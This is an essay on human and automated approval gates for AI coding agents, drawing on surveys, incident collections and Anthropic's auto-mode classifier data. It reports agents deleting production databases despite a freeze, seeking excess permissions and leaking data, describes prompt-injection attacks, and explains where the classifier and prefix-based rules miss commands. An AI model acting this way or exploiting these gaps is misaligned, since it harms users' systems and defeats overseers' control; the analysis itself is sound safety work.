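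How often people complained about a failure on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). For example, agents getting around a security control made up 1.3% of the complaints, but 5 of the 17 participants asked about it had seen it happen. These estimates are rough because so few people were asked each question. Participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so counts that rely on people noticing failures may miss them.

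Field evidence is more useful for finding out how people set up their gates and how particular harmful actions got past them.

### How many gates stand open

Claude Code can request permission before it runs a command, but its users largely decide how often it does. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing some kind of shell command in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

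The 62% is the least informative of these figures. It covers anyone who has ever done either thing, so a developer who once silenced requests for a harmless command presumably counts the same as one who never sees a request. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in a sandbox, where switching off the requests may be sensible.

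Still, people can't refuse wrong actions when approval requests are switched off. If approvers catch 59.6% of wrong actions wherever a gate is working, as in Yan's experiment, and a quarter of all wrong actions happen in sessions without a gate, the overall catch rate is 44.7%. The actual drop could be smaller if people switch requests off mainly for projects where little can go wrong, or larger if they do so for long runs in which the agent takes many more actions.

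### What developers say they check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026. They recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey panel, and discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or suspicious. That left 203 people in 25 countries. Half used coding agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code.

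The most common safeguard, reported by 63% of respondents, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. For each kind of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. A company therefore can't assume that its best code reviewer is also its best approver. Developers who compared the old and new code line by line, however, looked more closely at four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives developers something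 concrete to check, though those who make it may be more thorough in general.

Of the 147 developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. People who admit to one thing on a questionnaire may be readier to admit to another, and the survey can't show whether the habit or the knowledge came first, so the gap probably doesn't mean that warnings make people careless.

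Approving a request without close review is not necessarily a mistake, since many requests are harmless. The survey also had no question about rules that allow actions in advance, so some people may have looked careful because they had few requests left to answer.

The developers' reasons for stepping in are perhaps more surprising:

| Why developers intervened | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
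| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A gate that holds only dangerous commands would not address the most common problem here, an agent working on the wrong task. When asked where agents should stop and check, 65% of developers chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted agents to ask whenever the instructions were ambiguous.

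How much autonomy an agent gets depends more on the developer using it than on the task. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the autonomy they reported granting, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. Two people on one team may therefore set quite different gates for the same agent doing the same work, unless the team agrees on the settings. Only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had allowed.

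### Treating the plan as a record

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised their agents by setting limits beforehand, working out a plan with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

The developers rarely watched the agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did only skimmed it. They had split the work into small pieces that an agent finished quickly and that they could test separately, which made this less reckless than it sounds. Some had also found that correcting an agent mid-run didn't work. One developer would instead stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

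When reviewing the result, several developers relied on the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan, raised any objections, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking a plan is much quicker than checking the code, and these developers had often put a lot of work into the plan. But in the plan-following test described earlier, agents frequently skipped or reordered their declared steps, and a developer who compares the result only with the plan won't notice when this happens.

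Mittal and colleagues had a language model search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had carried out a task. It found 6,623, of which 763 (11.5%) concerned an agent that departed from the expected course, for example from a plan the user had approved. The only more common complaints were that agents kept running without making progress (15.4%) or ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%). In a check against human labels, 95% of the model's labels were right, but it missed about a third of what people had found.

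Complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking outnumbered complaints about needless questions by 276 to 81. This doesn't show that agents ask too little, because people whose files have disappeared have more reason to post than people who can click through excessive requests or switch them off.

The agents may be getting better at following directions. Complaints about ignored instructions, departures from plans and related failures fell from 31% to 21% of all complaints over the 18 months. Because these are shares, the drop could also reflect an increase in other complaints, and complaints about wasted time and money did rise.

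Other developers check the result against the plan because they don't trust the agent to follow it. Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, chosen because they discussed supervision at length. One developer reviewed each result for anything outside the plan and treated any addition as a problem, even if it looked reasonable. Another wrote a "change contract" before starting, which listed the files the agent could change and what it must not touch. If software enforced such a list, it would work much like the limits on the Toronto laboratory's agent.

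Careful planning also lets people stop watching the agent. Some developers in the threads reported leaving agents to run for days. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed did other work or watched YouTube while waiting. Like the finance manager who accepts a plan and goes home, such a developer does not supervise the individual steps.

### What 695 incidents can and can't show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, assembled the largest collection of incidents discussed here. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as of 17 June 2026. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, records the databases had tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then read the linked news reports and dropped 255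 records in which the system wasn't an agent, no harm had occurred, or the failure hadn't arisen between an agent and the people dealing with it.

In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 overall. However, none of the 23 needed a new category.

The remaining 695 incidents span a decade and involve a very broad range of systems counted as agents. They include companion chatbots and a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot engaged. Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. The person took part in each of the agent's contributions in 453 incidents, and the agent led in the other 242.

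All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups, so keeping a person involved at every step did not rule out any of them. Involvement may still affect how often failures occur, but the databases contain only failures, and nobody knows how many hours of each kind of use passed without one.

Wang and colleagues name four ways in which an approval step can let a harmful action through:

- The agent skips it.
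- It doesn't cover the one operation that matters.
- The agent acts with the authority of the person who was supposed to be the check.
- The person approves without scrutiny.

For the last of these they cite earlier research on automated recommendations, not an incident. Some of their cases show where a gate would have helped and where it wouldn't, although the right-hand column here is conjecture based on short accounts:

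| What happened | What an approval gate might have done |
|---|---|
| A request worded as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records | Held the export until somebody looked, though the approver would still have had to doubt a routine-looking request |
| A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds | Held the deletion, provided that the gate covered it |
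| An agent at Lovable, a website-building service, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 applications went live with it | Very little, because each request to publish would have looked normal |
| An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list | Asked the agent's user, who wasn't the one losing a place |
| Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 government report with invented references | Nothing new, because the report had already passed through people's hands |

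The PocketOS deletion happened too fast for a stop button to help. Wang and colleagues count 60 incidents in which people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these were among the 242 incidents in which the agent led. The PocketOS agent used an access key that was issued for managing domain names but could also delete production data. A team that believed the key could only manage domain names would have left deletion off its list of dangerous actions, and so put its approval gate in the wrong place.

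We can't calculate a failure rate for gates from these incidents, because neither database records whether an approval step existed. Wang and colleagues also grouped users who approved a plan before it ran with users who saw only a summary afterwards. They dropped records without actual harm, which would exclude any incident in which an approver refused in time to prevent harm.

### Replit's deleted database

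In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database. The company's founder had placed the agent under a freeze and repeatedly told it to make no changes, but it ran destructive commands against the live system anyway. He learned of the deletion after it was complete. The agent wrote in its report, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

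That sentence is better read as generated text that happens to agree with the founder's account than as a confession. The cause is fairly clear without it. As with Summer Yue's emails, the safeguard was only an instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that users typed constraints of this kind into the same channel as their other instructions, where the agent could weigh them against everything else it had been told.

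So this incident belongs with those that had no gate. An approver would also have found the request to delete the production database unusually easy to refuse, since the founder had already decided that nothing should change and judging it would have taken no expertise.

### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

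Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It also called the event extremely limited. In its statement of 20 February, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

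Two approvals could have prevented the outage. One was built into Kiro, which Amazon says asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. If so, either the engineer approved the action or somebody had changed the default, and it isn't clear from the published accounts which happened. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was reviewing each request.

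The other was the approval of a second person, which such changes normally required. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. It also reported that the engineers in this case, and in a second one involving a different Amazon tool, had not needed anyone else's approval. Amazon says the second incident affected no customer-facing AWS service. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro as having bypassed the two-person rule. That wording may credit the agent with too much initiative, because on the newspaper's account the rule would not have stopped anyone using that engineer's access.

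The outage therefore fits best among the cases where an agent could pass a gate without asking. Amazon's explanation is compatible with this. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but its argument doesn't address whether an engineer would have done so to fix a bug.

Afterwards, AWS trained its staff and introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The old permissions had let one engineer be both requester and approver, and the new rule separates those roles. A second reviewer is a reasonable remedy for excessive permissions whether a person or an agent uses them, so these measures are compatible with the claim of user error, though The Decoder sees a tension between them.

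### When a person said yes, or no

It is hard to find detailed public accounts of a person reading a harmful request and approving it, although the engineer at Amazon may have done this. Approvers have little reason to publicize such a decision, and the damage is usually recorded as something else. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. If that code later fails, the incident report will probably describe a software bug. Anthropic did find serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for in some real Claude Code sessions under manual approval. The next section compares manually approved sessions with sessions under Anthropic's automated reviewer.

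Refusals that prevented harm are harder still to document. The best evidence that they happen is that 34% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. They may have been answering a permission request or watching the screen, and the survey didn't measure how often they stepped in or how many such commands they missed. Still, it's unlikely that all of them were mistaken.

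The three most specific published cases of a gate preventing harm come from inside Anthropic, where an automated reviewer stopped the agent each time. In one, an agent was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand computing units, with deletions queued that would have destroyed training runs in progress. In another, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the publication and asked the user what to do next, but Anthropic doesn't report the user's answer.

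## Giving the approver's job to a second AI model

The reviewer in those three cases was *auto mode*, a Claude Code setting in which a second AI model, instead of the user, decides on permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March as a trial for customers on one business plan, and the company opened it to everyone on 10 July.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on at that point. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default on every plan for terminal and code-editor sessions in recent versions of the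 program. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users can switch from auto mode back to manual approval unless their organisation has fixed the setting.

### What the second model reads

Most actions never reach the second model, the classifier. Software first applies the user's standing rules, then allows most actions that only read data and most edits to files in the project folder. The rest, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network, go to the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

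The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and withholds tool results because they can contain planted instructions. But without these, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job 4417, the number may have come from a lookup or the agent may have made it up.

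Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs and found that the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach when it was also given the explanations and results. It missed the fewest cases when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

In the design Anthropic described in March, a quick check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

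| | Good actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted that the reasoning step lets more wrong actions through because it also blocks far fewer good ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 actions are wrong. The quick check alone would stop about 47 of them and block about 850 good actions. With the reasoning step added, the system would stop about 42 wrong actions and block about 40 good ones.

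The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 real cases (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission for a *force push*, which overwrites a project's shared history.

### What it blocks

The long default list includes sending sensitive data outside the company, releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and granting access rights. Several entries protect the gate itself. The classifier should stop the agent from approving its own pull request, merging one that no human has approved, starting another agent with approvals switched off, or typing into Claude Code's own window to change its permissions.

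Users can lift most of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. This permission normally covers only one action.

The classifier also enforces limits that a user types into the conversation, such as "don't push". It reads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Summer Yue thinks she lost hers this way. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must stay in force.

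Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule is on a list of *hard denials*. Companies can add to the list, but a company that writes its own and leaves out the default entries removes the built-in rule.

Commands that would delete a whole disk or home directory normally bypass the classifier. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user instead, and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered requests, it refuses further such commands immediately. This reverses the default in the shop's ten-minute rule, as suggested earlier. The protection covers only two deletion commands, in forms the software recognises, and other commands can delete the same files.

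### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and carries on, usually by trying something safer. The user sees a notice and can allow a retry. A mistaken block therefore usually means one extra attempt, whereas a gate that waits for a person would stop the work.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about each action again. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

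OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Codex works inside a sandbox and must request permission to do anything beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate Codex agent that answers these requests in place of the user, without changing the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI, the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes for permission to fetch a web page.

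### 937 of 1,053

In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and did equally well late in long sessions.

The commands were plainly dangerous, so they were easier to recognise than many real mistakes. The classifier missed 17% of real overreach, though Anthropic has changed it since that measurement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

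Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions from a company called Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That sounds like a triumph for the reviewer, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The same test reveals more about Auto-review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about seven-tenths. (OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.)

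### What a person adds behind the model

Auto mode missed 116 of the planted commands. If a person had reviewed everything it let through, how many of the 116 would the person have stopped? Anthropic reports that testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
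| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If their errors were independent, the earlier formula for two checks implies that testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands auto mode missed, or about 16. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. So people and the model tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some looked less alarming than others.

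The testers added so little mainly because they refused so few commands of any kind. The overlap is only a small part of the problem, since even with 16 catches instead of six, the pair would have stopped just 90.5%. An approver who caught 59.6%, as Yan's participants did, and whose errors were independent of the model's would have stopped about 69 of the 116 and brought the total to 95.5%.

Having an ordinary user who clicks through requests review proposals after the model is poor value. Suppose 50 of 10,000 proposals are wrong and each human review costs $1. After the model's review, about five or six wrong proposals remain among more than 9,900. A person who catches 5% of them stops one error in about 35,000 reviews, so an average error would have to cost about $35,000 to justify paying for the reviews. Wrong proposals would also be about nine times rarer, which could make people miss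 a larger share of them.

These results may not hold for an attentive expert. The testers had nothing at stake and weren't chosen for their knowledge of the system that a command would damage. The finance manager knows things that aren't in the model's input, so his errors should overlap less with the model's. The experiment also didn't test a model and a human approver working together. The testers weren't told that a model had already accepted the command, and people who know that may check less carefully. A company could test its own approvers by planting errors that its automated reviewer is known to miss and counting how many they catch.

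### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severity was scored from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

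In the flagged sessions, harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is the only published comparison from real work, but the difference it found may not be due to auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and the people who turned it on may have had different projects, newer models or better habits. Some harm in the manual sessions may also have involved no human decision, since a standing rule can allow a command without an approval request.

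The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind of session. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as the other kind, perhaps because they run longer, auto mode would have had a higher rate of serious harm across all sessions.

The grading could also favour auto mode. The classifier's most common mistake was to treat an action as authorised when the user had not consented to it. A grading model that made the same mistake would mark the resulting harm as something the user had asked for and leave it out of the count. It could make that mistake in manual sessions too, but harmful actions in auto mode are more likely to look authorised, because those are the ones the classifier lets through. A blind human check of a sample would show how much this matters.

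### Ordinary-looking actions

A command to wipe a disk looks dangerous whoever sent it, but many harmful business actions look normal and are wrong only because of a rule or fact that the action itself doesn't show. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well AI models judge such cases.

The study used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Agents handled 2,160 conversations for an airline and a shop, each with a written policy. In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that can't be cancelled under the policy. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im uses the term *premature commitment* for cases like this, where the agent changes the database when it should have left it alone. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the models' verdicts and confirmed 11 premature commitments.

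Three OpenAI models then judged the same conversations, with and without the policy document:

| Judge | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The weaker models passed nearly everything. Sol, a far newer model, caught every premature commitment once it had the policy, but it also failed almost three-quarters of the correct conversations. An approval gate with that error rate would refuse most good work.

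A simple rule with no AI caught all 11 and wrongly flagged only two of the correct conversations. It flagged a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task didn't call for it, or didn't change it when the task did. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an unexpected change was part of Im's definition of a premature commitment. The annotators judged the decision to change or not change the data wrong in 53 conversations, of which the rule caught 24 and Sol without the policy caught 34. The rule also relied on the benchmark's answer key for what each task required. A company would have to write those requirements itself for each type of request.

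Im also put a model in front of the database as a gate. Without it, agents made premature commitments in 11.1% of conversations, nearly all of them in the airline tasks. Adding the gate made no statistically significant difference. In the shop tasks it seemed to make results worse, though that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Im traced two of the failures to the summary given to the reviewing model, which kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status came at character 950, so the model couldn't confirm it and repeatedly rejected a legitimate change.

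These results don't contradict the 89%. Im's judges scored finished conversations and, unlike Claude Code's classifier, could read the agent's courteous explanations. There were also only eleven cases, and all the models came from one company. But the shop's duplicate refunds are more like the cancelled reservation than like a command to wipe a disk, because each refund looks routine.

### The argument for replacing the person

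Anthropic's case for handing routine approvals to a model rests on several claims, the last of them unstated:

1. People who answer routine requests all day stop few dangerous actions.
2. A model stops more, and doesn't tire.
3. Constant requests drive people to switch approvals off altogether.
4. A person adds little once the model has checked.
5. A person's approval has no value beyond the errors it stops.

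If all five hold, routine approval by a person takes time and has almost no benefit. The time matters more as sessions grow longer or run in parallel, when human oversight "becomes the bottleneck", as Vorwerck puts it. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although keen users may already have been more productive.

Anthropic's testers stopped little of the overreach, but Yan's participants stopped more than half. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and recommended it to people who had been skipping approvals. In August, auto mode became the default for careful users too, unless they had chosen a different setting. Anthropic justified the change by comparing auto mode with the typical user, and careful users may well be a minority.

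**A model stops more than people do.** Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every few steps, but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. How much this matters depends partly on how many more actions agents take when nobody has to approve each one. The testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through, so agents could propose nearly eight times as many under auto mode before more got past. Compared with Yan's approvers, who let 40.4% of overreach through, the margin is less than four times, or about 2.4 times if auto mode misses 17%.

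Willison also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, so most human approvers would presumably accept it too. The attack is therefore a stronger reason to limit what an agent can access, as Willison prefers, than to keep a human approver.

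Related models may make the same mistakes. In Claude Code, one company trained both the planner and the reviewer. If both tend to read a vague request as permission, the reviewer will accept the actions that the planner should not have proposed. Hiding the planner's explanations from the reviewer prevents the planner from persuading it but doesn't change what the two models learned in training. Asking the same model again doesn't solve the problem either. In Im's study, the main judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. Nobody has published a test of whether a reviewer from another company would catch more of Claude's mistakes, so the size of this problem is unknown.

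Nearly all the favourable numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the product and paid for both the 1,053-person study and the Trajectory Labs test. Anthropic did publish the 17% miss rate, which it had no obligation to disclose. Willison wants more independent confirmation, particularly of the claims about planted instructions.

**Requests drive people to switch approvals off.** This is the best-supported claim, based on the counts of Claude Code settings and sessions given earlier. Gusto, a payroll company, also adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to skip approvals. People who skip approvals would otherwise have no reviewer, so an automated one that catches 83% or 89% is a large improvement.

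**A person adds little.** The overlap table supports this for inattentive approvers. It says nothing about people who know something the model doesn't.

A finance manager who approves $3,296 in refunds judges whether the payments are right and commits the shop's money, which he has the authority to do. A model can judge the payments, perhaps better than he can, but it can't commit the money, because it has no budget and nobody has made it answerable for one. When auto mode allows an action, the model is estimating what the user has authorised. Any real authority comes from whoever decided to let the model approve actions, much as a standing rule's authority comes from whoever set it. That person may be an administrator who weighed the risks or a user who never noticed the default.

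The default rules can also change. In March, auto mode's defaults blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. According to the November documentation, they now allow it. Companies can write stricter rules, but a company that relies on the defaults lets its supplier decide how much risk to accept.

Auto mode also mainly checks whether the user wanted the action, so it guards against overreach by the planner but is a weak check on the user's own mistakes. Suppose the head of support tells the agent to refund all 412 customers on the list. Her instruction names the action, so this kind of reviewer would likely approve all the payments, including the thirty-one duplicates. It does the job of a requester who approves her own agent's work, and the finance manager's review is still missing.

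### Where Anthropic still wants a person

Anthropic's post making auto mode the default still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

A company can follow this advice and still use auto mode. It can write "ask" rules for particular commands, which make Claude Code wait for a person's approval even if the classifier would have judged the action safe. But the rules only match how a command begins, so a rule for `git push`, which sends code to a shared project, misses the same command with an option inserted between the two words. When the check must be reliable, Anthropic suggests using a separate program that inspects the command's full text. The shop's executor doesn't have this weakness, because every refund has to go through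 it regardless of how the agent words the command.

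## When an approval makes the approver responsible

If the executor pays the thirty-one customers a second time, the log will show the finance manager's name beside the approval, and an auditor may conclude that the mistake was his. Whether that is fair depends on what he could have known and done when the request arrived. Legal responsibility depends on rules that mostly predate AI agents.

### What an effective approver needs

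Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what would happen if she intervened.
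- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. She may lose this if she is exhausted, or if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests proper weight.

Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as together sufficient for moral responsibility. So on their account, an effective approver is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

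A clerk who has 20 seconds for each request may have plenty of time to check one $8 refund shown beside the customer's earlier repayments. With a list of 412 names, she has about a twentieth of a second per name, so she lacks epistemic access and, on this account, isn't responsible for the duplicates she misses. She does know she hasn't read the list, though, and she could refuse any request she has no time to check. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive, and refusing is a real option for her if she can keep her job afterwards. She may therefore bear some blame for approving the list unread, but whoever set the 20-second limit bears more.

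An expert whose refusals are always overruled has epistemic access without causal power. He reads each request carefully and spots the duplicates, but a director releases the money anyway. People in his position seem to notice that they lack causal power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one, and they also felt less knowledgeable. The expert's refusals still have some value, because they show that the director acted against advice.

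The third person is a manager whose bonus depends on how many requests she clears. She has the time, knowledge and authority to review them, so she is morally responsible for what she approves. If the bonus makes her careless, she is also ineffective, though it may not, since plenty of people work carefully even when it costs them money. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work might help. Changing the manager's bonus seems a more direct remedy than making her work more satisfying.

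The clerk and the manager would leave identical entries in an ordinary log, although the manager deserves far more of the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

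One of her cases is Three Mile Island, the nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

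Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and raised a similar concern through a different argument. Applied to approval gates, the two arguments imply that approvers miss too many errors to protect anyone, but their presence makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. They also imply that when the system does harm, people blame the approver, although others made most of the decisions that led to it.

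Human approvers often fail to protect people from a system's mistakes. Green cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States did disagree with software that scored defendants' risk, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. The usual remedies did little. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and people kept deferring to automation even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

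Most of this evidence concerns predictions about people, which are hard for anyone to judge. Checking a refund against a payment record is easier. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the experiments on AI agents described earlier, catch rates ranged from 13.6% to 75.8%. Approvers therefore appear unreliable but not useless.

**The presence of human approvers makes a faulty system look safe.** In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing, provided that they kept their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway. Austria's public employment service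 praised an algorithm for its precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

AI companies can take the same two positions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that guidelines and on-screen messages include instructions to audit and double-check an agent's work, but users have almost no means of doing so. These examples make the claim believable, but they don't show how many organisations would have held back a system without a human reviewer to point to.

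**The approver gets the blame.** In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and it had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Before investigators reported this, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

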